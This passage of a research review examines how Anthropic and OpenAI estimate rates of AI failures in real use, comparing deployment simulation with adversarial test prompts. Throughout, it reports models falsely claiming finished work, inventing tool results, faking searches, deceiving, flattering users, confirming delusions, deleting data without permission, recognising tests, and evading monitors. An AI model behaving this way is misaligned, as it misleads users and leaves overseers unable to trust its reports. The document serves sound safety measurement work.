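Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited time, so the researchers used feedback conversations to look for a trend. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rate of actualised disempowerment appeared to rise in the summer, then fell at the end of the period.

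Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp increase. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to these models, partly because it took several months, and the effect of a new model alone should appear at once. Personal subjects also became more common in the feedback, but this can't fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those subjects too.

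Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems with Claude, or the people who send feedback may have changed. The researchers also suggest that better models could produce the trend by failing less at ordinary tasks. Suppose 500 of 10,000 feedback conversations show potential for disempowerment and 4,000 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints and nothing else changes, the total falls to 8,000. The share showing potential for disempowerment then rises from 5% to 6.25%, although no more people are at risk.

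The study can't separate these explanations. A random sample of 1.5 million conversations from a later week, graded with the same model and prompts, would not depend on who sends feedback, though what people discuss with Claude could still change.

Users' ratings are a poor way to find this kind of failure. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and so did those with signs of actualised reality distortion. A user whom Claude has convinced of something false usually has no reason to complain. Ratings were below average only for conversations with signs of actualised value-judgement or action distortion, and those signs often included regret.

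### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

The estimates that OpenAI published in October 2025 cover three kinds of distress:

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (users), or any suicidal thoughts or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

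The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the first two shares at about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI says the categories overlap, so adding the shares would count some people twice. The share of users in at least one category is between 0.15%, if the overlap is complete, and 0.37%, if there is none.

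OpenAI calls these figures an initial analysis that may change materially. It explains that small differences in method can greatly change the measured rates of such rare events, and compares false flags to those in testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. OpenAI reports the same rate, one message in 10,000, for psychosis or mania. It doesn't publish the precision of its flags, so readers can't tell how much false flags affect its figures.

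The figure for users could be less reliable than the one for messages, because true cases tend to be concentrated in a few people while false flags may be scattered over many. Suppose OpenAI counts a user as soon as one message is flagged, each false flag falls on a different person, and users send an average of 25.7 messages a week. Even if 86% of flags were correct, the other 14% would account for about half of the 0.07% of users counted. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement how it gets from messages to users, so this example shows only how large the error could be.

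All these figures describe the user's state, not the quality of ChatGPT's replies. Readers could estimate how often the model fails only if OpenAI also published the share of these messages that received a bad reply.

OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in real traffic by 65% for mental health emergencies and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. These are relative reductions, and the published figures don't show how often ChatGPT replied badly before the update. At 18 billion messages a week, about 1.8 million would show signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT had previously answered 10% of them badly, a 65% reduction would lower the number of bad replies from 180,000 a week to 63,000. If it had answered 1% badly, the number would fall from 18,000 to 6,300.

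OpenAI also reports that the updated model gave satisfactory replies in 92% of test conversations on mental health. It would be a mistake to apply the remaining 8% to the 1.8 million messages because, according to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI built the tests around cases that earlier models handled badly.

The disempowerment study mixes user states and model behaviour too. Severe vulnerability, which Opus 4.5 found in about 1 in 300 conversations, describes the user. Severe reality distortion mostly describes the model, since it depends on Claude confirming a delusion or making something up. Ratings for action and value-judgement distortion depend on both. Anthropic describes users as voluntarily giving up their judgement and Claude as going along with it. To measure how often the model fails, a company would have to decide whether Claude should have refused to write a message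 or make a choice for the user.

### Comparing the published figures

Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users, and selected the ones where people sought guidance from the roughly 639,000 that remained. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the main results on his blog. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

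AEI, a US think tank, reports that OpenAI found a deception rate of 2.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, less than half of o3's. In later system cards, OpenAI also estimates how often GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 would produce prohibited content in ordinary use, but these are forecasts made before release.

| Source | What it counts | Rate | Population and period | Method | Published check of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
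| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% of conversations | Consumer Claude.ai, 12–19 December 2025 | Haiku 4.5 screen, then Opus 4.5 ratings | One person's labels on 50 feedback conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe user vulnerability | About 0.3% of conversations | As above | As above | As above |
| Willison, quoting Anthropic | Sycophantic replies | 9% of guidance conversations | Claude.ai, filtered for unique users, March–April 2026 | Automatic classifier | None quoted |
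| OpenAI | Signs of psychosis or mania in users | 0.07% of weekly users, 0.01% of messages | ChatGPT, published October 2025 | Detection based on OpenAI's own definitions | No precision or sensitivity given |
| AEI, from OpenAI | Deception by the model | 4.8% of o3's responses, 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's | Conversations representative of ChatGPT use, published 2025 | Monitor that reads the chain of thought | 81% precision, 84% sensitivity |

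Two of these figures are almost identical but measure different things. Claude showed severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations, and 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania. The Claude figure is based mainly on what the AI did, and the ChatGPT figure on what users wrote. If the AI calmly disagreed with a delusional user, the exchange would count towards the ChatGPT figure but not the Claude figure. The figures also use different units, conversations and weekly users.

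Even two Anthropic figures on a similar subject don't match. Claude was sycophantic in 25% of guidance conversations about relationships, but about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The definitions probably explain much of the gap, because occasional sycophancy counts as only mild reality distortion in the disempowerment study. The two studies also covered different months and used different groups of conversations. The 9% for all guidance can't be compared with a rate for all traffic, because it is a share of only the conversations in which people ask for guidance.

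The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking is more reliable because the same company measured the same behaviour with the same kind of monitor. It still depends on the monitor being equally good at detecting deception in both models. OpenAI warns that its distress figures may not be comparable even with its own future figures, because its definitions and tools will change.

### Who has checked the figures

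The disempowerment study had two authors from outside Anthropic, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud. They supervised the project and helped write the paper, but Mrinank Sharma, then listed at Anthropic, conducted all the experimental analysis. Sharma and colleagues presented the paper in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Conference reviewers can judge whether a method is sound, but they don't normally regrade private data.

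OpenAI involved more outsiders in its work on sensitive conversations, with over 170 clinicians helping. Some of them reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' replies, and pairs of experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. That agreement doesn't show whether OpenAI correctly identified the 0.07% of users it reported as showing signs of psychosis or mania.

Neither publication describes outsiders checking a sample of the flags behind its prevalence figures. The Imperial College team that examined Anthropic's 2026 pilot tested privacy, not accuracy. The companies' own human checks are also limited. For its study of people who turn to Claude for support and companionship, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with those of human raters, but only on conversations that users had opted in to share.

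Sharma and colleagues have published their grading prompts, so anyone can run them on WildChat and read the conversations that Opus 4.5 flags, although the grader's precision could differ on Claude.ai. An outside group with the access Anthropic gave in its pilot could run the prompts on a new sample of Claude traffic to check whether the rate of 1 in 6,000 recurs. But the group couldn't read the conversations, so if the grader made the same mistakes again, the original rate would seem to be confirmed.

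## Whether scores on adversarial prompts predict rates in real use

Before releasing a model, a company has no real conversations to count, so it relies mostly on test scores. Many of its tests use inputs that made earlier models fail. Williams and colleagues checked whether scores on such inputs predict how often a failure occurs after release. They also tried an alternative called deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers messages that real users sent to its predecessor.

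In December 2025, three of the researchers published a post on OpenAI's alignment blog about tests built from production conversations. The 2026 study uses slightly refined versions of that post's categories of misaligned behaviour.

### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
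2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix a grader prompt for each failure pattern and measure the share of replies that the grader flags. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, for example, the researchers had it answer messages that users had sent to GPT-5.2. The earlier replies in each conversation still came from GPT-5.2, and the simulation stopped after one new reply, so it couldn't show how users would respond to GPT-5.4. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

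The study covers four models in the GPT-5 series, with about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the other three. All the conversations are from consumer ChatGPT, with the exclusions described earlier. Software first removed account identifiers and other identifying details, and the researchers publish only totals and statistical comparisons.

GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 failure patterns. Eleven concern harmful content or unsafe replies to vulnerable users, and nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as lying about the results of a web search. For the misaligned behaviours, the grader also read the model's chain of thought. One of these behaviours is falsely claiming to have finished a task or answered a question, which the grader found in 259.1 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, or about 1 in 390.

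### Prompts that had caused failures before

OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content, Challenging Prompts, consists of real users' prompts that OpenAI chose because they had made earlier models misbehave. This selection makes them similar to red-team findings, but they are probably closer to ordinary use than most of those findings, since users wrote them.

Williams and colleagues compared the scores with production rates for nine kinds of disallowed content across three model changes, for a total of 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of the 13, and simulation predicted it in 12.

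| Failure pattern | Models compared | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Simulation, per 100,000 turns | Production, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 0% → 0% | 0.7 → 1.3 | 0.1 → 2.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| Hate | GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | 15.9% → 2.1% | 37.9 → 27.6 | 38.0 → 17.8 |
| Sexual content | GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 | 53.0 → 88.7 |
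| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 7.7% → 0% | 19.7 → 12.0 | 13.2 → 11.4 |

For violent wrongdoing, the failure rate on the adversarial prompts more than doubled while the production rate nearly halved. Both methods correctly predicted that the rate for hate would fall, though it fell much more steeply on the prompts than in production. Both wrongly predicted a fall in the rate for sexual content.

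The difference between the prompts' 7 correct predictions and simulation's 12 depends heavily on extremism. None of the four models failed on the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, and the researchers counted all three predictions as wrong. Without extremism, the prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases and simulation in 9 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, neither method was much better than guessing. The prompts predicted 9 correctly and simulation predicted 8.

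The extremism test may be too small to detect such a rare failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores of 92.5%, 96.2% and 98.1% on it for later models, which match 4, 2 and 1 failures on 53 prompts. On a test of that size, a model that fails on 5% of such prompts would still have about a 7% chance of a perfect score. The change in production is also uncertain, because a rate of 2.0 per 100,000 means only about four cases in 200,000 conversations.

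A model can pass every prompt in a test and hardly improve in real use. On non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed on none of the test prompts, but its failure rate in production was only 1.8 per 100,000 turns lower than GPT-5.2's. This would happen if situations like those in the test made up 23 of every 100,000 turns, GPT-5.2 failed in 7.7% of them and GPT-5.4 in none, and nothing else changed. The remaining 11.4 failures per 100,000 turns would then come from situations that the test didn't cover.

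Choosing test prompts because an earlier model failed on them can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on each prompt in a large group, and the company keeps only the prompts that caused a failure. If the company ran the same model on those prompts again, about 90% would get an acceptable reply.

### Converting a test score into a rate

GPT-5.4's ratio of test score to production rate varied by category. It was the 330 given earlier for harassment, about 1,230 for graphic violence and 61 for sexual content. If a company estimated production rates by dividing every test score by 330, violence would therefore look nearly four times as common as it was, and sexual content less than a fifth as common.

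The scores still give some indication of which failures are common. The rank correlation between the nine scores and the nine production rates, calculated from the published figures, is 0.78 for GPT-5.4 but 0.39 for GPT-5.2.

Williams and colleagues gave the prompts a better chance by fitting a separate conversion for each failure pattern:

log(production rate) = α × log(failure rate on the prompts) + β

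With α and β estimated from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the formula predicted seven of GPT-5.4's nine rates to within a factor of about two, although three models are very few for fitting a line. The other two predictions were for the patterns with no failures on the prompts. The formula predicted 0.7 cases of non-violent wrongdoing per 100,000 turns, but the measured rate was 11.4. For extremism, it predicted 0.1 and the measured rate was 4.6. Simulation predicted 12.0 for non-violent wrongdoing and 1.3 for extremism.

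Simulation gave the better estimate for six of the nine patterns, but the statistical evidence for its advantage is weak. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. Those forecasts gave a p-value (the probability of an advantage at least this large if the methods were equally good) of 0.13. On 20 April, after the release but before looking at the production results, they registered new forecasts from an improved simulation, and the p-value fell to 0.006. They then found a mistake in their estimates from Challenging Prompts. Correcting it improved those estimates and raised the p-value to 0.047. Because they made this correction after seeing the results, they say the test should not count as confirmatory.

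Scores for the same model can change between publications. Williams and colleagues took GPT-5.2's 7.7% failure rate on the non-violent wrongdoing prompts from the GPT-5.4 system card, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports 0.7%. OpenAI explains that it reports results for the latest versions of older models and that its tests vary somewhat. The same card gives GPT-5.5 a 13.2% failure rate on hate prompts, but OpenAI found that this score resulted from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

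### Simulation against the previous model's rate

A company can also forecast failure rates without testing, by assuming that each failure will be as common in the new model as in the old one. Across all 20 patterns, simulation did no better than this (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the results, per 100,000 turns.

| Failure pattern | GPT-5.2 in production | Simulation forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
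|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts the model's reasoning indicates are false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The second row is the strongest evidence for simulation. Lies about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. Its worst mistake was on calculator hacking, the fake browser searches described earlier. It predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

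To compare the methods, the researchers gave each forecast a penalty based on how unlikely it made the observed result:

penalty = −[r × ln(p) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast and r is the observed rate. The same proportional error gets a larger penalty when the failure is more common, so the comparison depends heavily on fabricated facts, the most common pattern. Simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 patterns, and it would have had the lower total without fabricated facts. Dropping a pattern after seeing the results would not be a fair test, but it shows how close the comparison was.

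Simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous rate did for 8 of the 11 patterns that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues emphasise the larger changes because they matter most for deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows before release which rates will change. Using the previous rate assumes no change, so it naturally does well where rates change little, but a company can never use it to predict that a failure is about to become more common.

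The forecasts look better over a longer period. Across 60 comparisons covering GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and production rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of that correlation is easy to achieve because some failures are always far more common than others. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5 and that the largest errors can be roughly ten times larger.

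### Where the forecasts go wrong

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to its own users' messages. These messages were the same as in production, so any difference in the failure rate had to come from the simulation or chance. Comparing this failure rate with the rate for GPT-5.4's replies to messages from GPT-5.2's users showed the effect of the different messages.

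The two errors multiply, so they can partly cancel. If the simulation halves a failure rate and the older messages raise it by 50%, the forecast is only 25% too low (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75).

The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the real product's, a problem they have since corrected. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search may return different results weeks later, or fail when it originally worked.

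The messages also change over time. The researchers took GPT-5.2's conversations from the more than seven weeks ending on 31 January and compared the forecasts with GPT-5.4's traffic from 12 to 26 March. Rates for a typical pattern varied more within one model's deployment than between models, but for the patterns that varied most, rates varied more between models. The researchers conclude that using only the most recent conversations might improve the forecasts.

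Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, but this was probably not a major source of error in the simulation. Asked to pick out tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests, which included coding benchmarks and tests for scheming. In two groups of alignment tests, the model reasoned about how it was being overseen or judged in 62% and 76% of transcripts, compared with 0.12% in production. A red-team prompt that looks like a test could therefore give the wrong failure rate even for the situation it imitates. This should affect Challenging Prompts less, because the prompts came from real users.

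### Failures that nobody has listed

The graders can count only failures that someone has already described. To look for others, the researchers ran an automated audit and worked out how common a new kind of misaligned behaviour would have to be for the audit to find it.

They assumed that the audit would find any new type that occurred at least 10 times in the roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, so each type could have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. If N is the number of conversations and θ is the true rate, this requires:

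Σ e^(−Nθ) × (Nθ)^i / i! ≤ 0.05 / 10, summed from i = 0 to 9

The sum falls to 0.5% when Nθ is about 20, so the limit is 20 / 700,000, or about 1 in 35,000 (0.00286%). Dividing 10 by 700,000 would give half that rate, but a failure at that lower rate would occur fewer than 10 times in 46% of samples.

The audit found no new type of failure in GPT-5.4's production traffic. If its assumptions hold, any new type occurred in fewer than 1 in 35,000 replies. For a product with 18 billion replies a week, that could still mean about 500,000 failures a week. The limit of 1 in 35,000 is nearly seven times as high as the 3/N rule would give if a perfect grader had looked for a known failure and found no cases.

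The weakest assumption is that the audit never misses a type that occurs 10 times. The only evidence for it is one case, in which the researchers ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking, which OpenAI hadn't known about before that model's release. This was an easy case, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the models studied.

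A different OpenAI monitor, which checks coding agents inside the company, gives some idea of how much harder unknown failures are to detect. On 21 real transcripts of serious misbehaviour, it gave a rating of 3 or more out of 4 in 97.6% of attempts. OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to simulate unanticipated failures. Fewer than half of the serious cases still got a 3, although 95% got at least a 2. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they could miss many unfamiliar failures.

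Before release, the size of the simulation also limits how rare a failure can be measured. OpenAI says its simulations cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In simulations of 200,000 replies each, a failure with that rate would occur once on average, but 37% of the simulations would not contain it at all.

### When the forecast and the result share a grader

The forecasts and the measured production rates come from the same graders, so close agreement between them doesn't show that either is correct. Suppose a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 50 others. The forecast and the measured production rate could then both be 60 per 100,000, six times the true rate.

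Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, and they acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. OpenAI adds that the labels may have limited precision for rare behaviours, and that its grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise than the others. According to the GPT-5.5 card, removing identifying details may also cause false flags for fabricated facts. To find the true rates, OpenAI would need to correct the counts using trusted labels from real traffic.

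Later forecasts show how much the measuring method can affect a predicted rate. In April 2026, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.5 would break its harassment policy in 56 of every 100,000 turns. In July, it predicted 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the next flagship. When OpenAI simulated both models with the newer method, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the fall between the two published figures probably comes from changes in the method.

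By July, OpenAI had changed its simulation too much to fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release. It says it will prioritise such checks in future system cards. It did test the new simulation by regenerating GPT-5.5's replies to that model's own users. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This test shows that the simulation resembles the product, but not how well it forecasts a new model's behaviour.

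OpenAI now compares simulations of the old and new models, so errors common to both partly cancel. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this comparison predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many patterns, so up to one in ten unchanged patterns would appear to have changed. Some of the smaller differences may therefore be noise.

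### Simulating coding agents

An unreleased coding agent can't safely repeat a user's task on live systems because it might delete files or leak data. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave that model the original transcript, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

As a test of realism, GPT-5.4 was given pairs of continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The test used only the OpenAI employees' coding runs described earlier.

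The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. When OpenAI monitored Sol's use inside the company, it saw increases of similar size, though the absolute rates remained low. This match is better evidence of the simulation's accuracy than realistic-looking transcripts alone, because the monitoring covered what Sol actually did.

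GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026, and OpenAI ran a simulation for it on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning it is harder to infer the model's behaviour from its reasoning. If the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour for this reason, the true improvement would be smaller than the drop in flags.

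### Repeating the simulation with public data

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat conversations could replace them. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a failure 63.9% of the time.

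Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the one in production, even though the conversations were two to three years old and came from people using much weaker models. The old conversations didn't need to contain the failure, because GPT-5.1 produced it when it answered the users' messages.

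Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full chain of thought. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which was not a statistically significant difference. Sheahan and Carroll, who included two more models, found an increase from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for one pattern, concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model believed.

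Estimates from WildChat were much less accurate for behaviour associated with agents. For six such patterns, including lies about tools and false claims of finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other patterns. Most WildChat conversations are short exchanges without tools. In the sample, about two thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

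Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged replies to 10,000 prompts using its own criteria for misalignment. The researchers then compared the results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both sets, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

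This suggests that adversarial tests can sometimes rank models in the same order as more ordinary conversations do, even when their scores are a poor guide to how often a particular failure occurs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest the rankings may agree because WildChat results reflect a general tendency that also affects serious misbehaviour, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults, such as complying too readily. Newer models also tended to do better on both measures, which would produce some agreement by itself. Outsiders don't know how often most of these models fail in production, so the comparison can't show whether either ranking matches the models' behaviour in real use.
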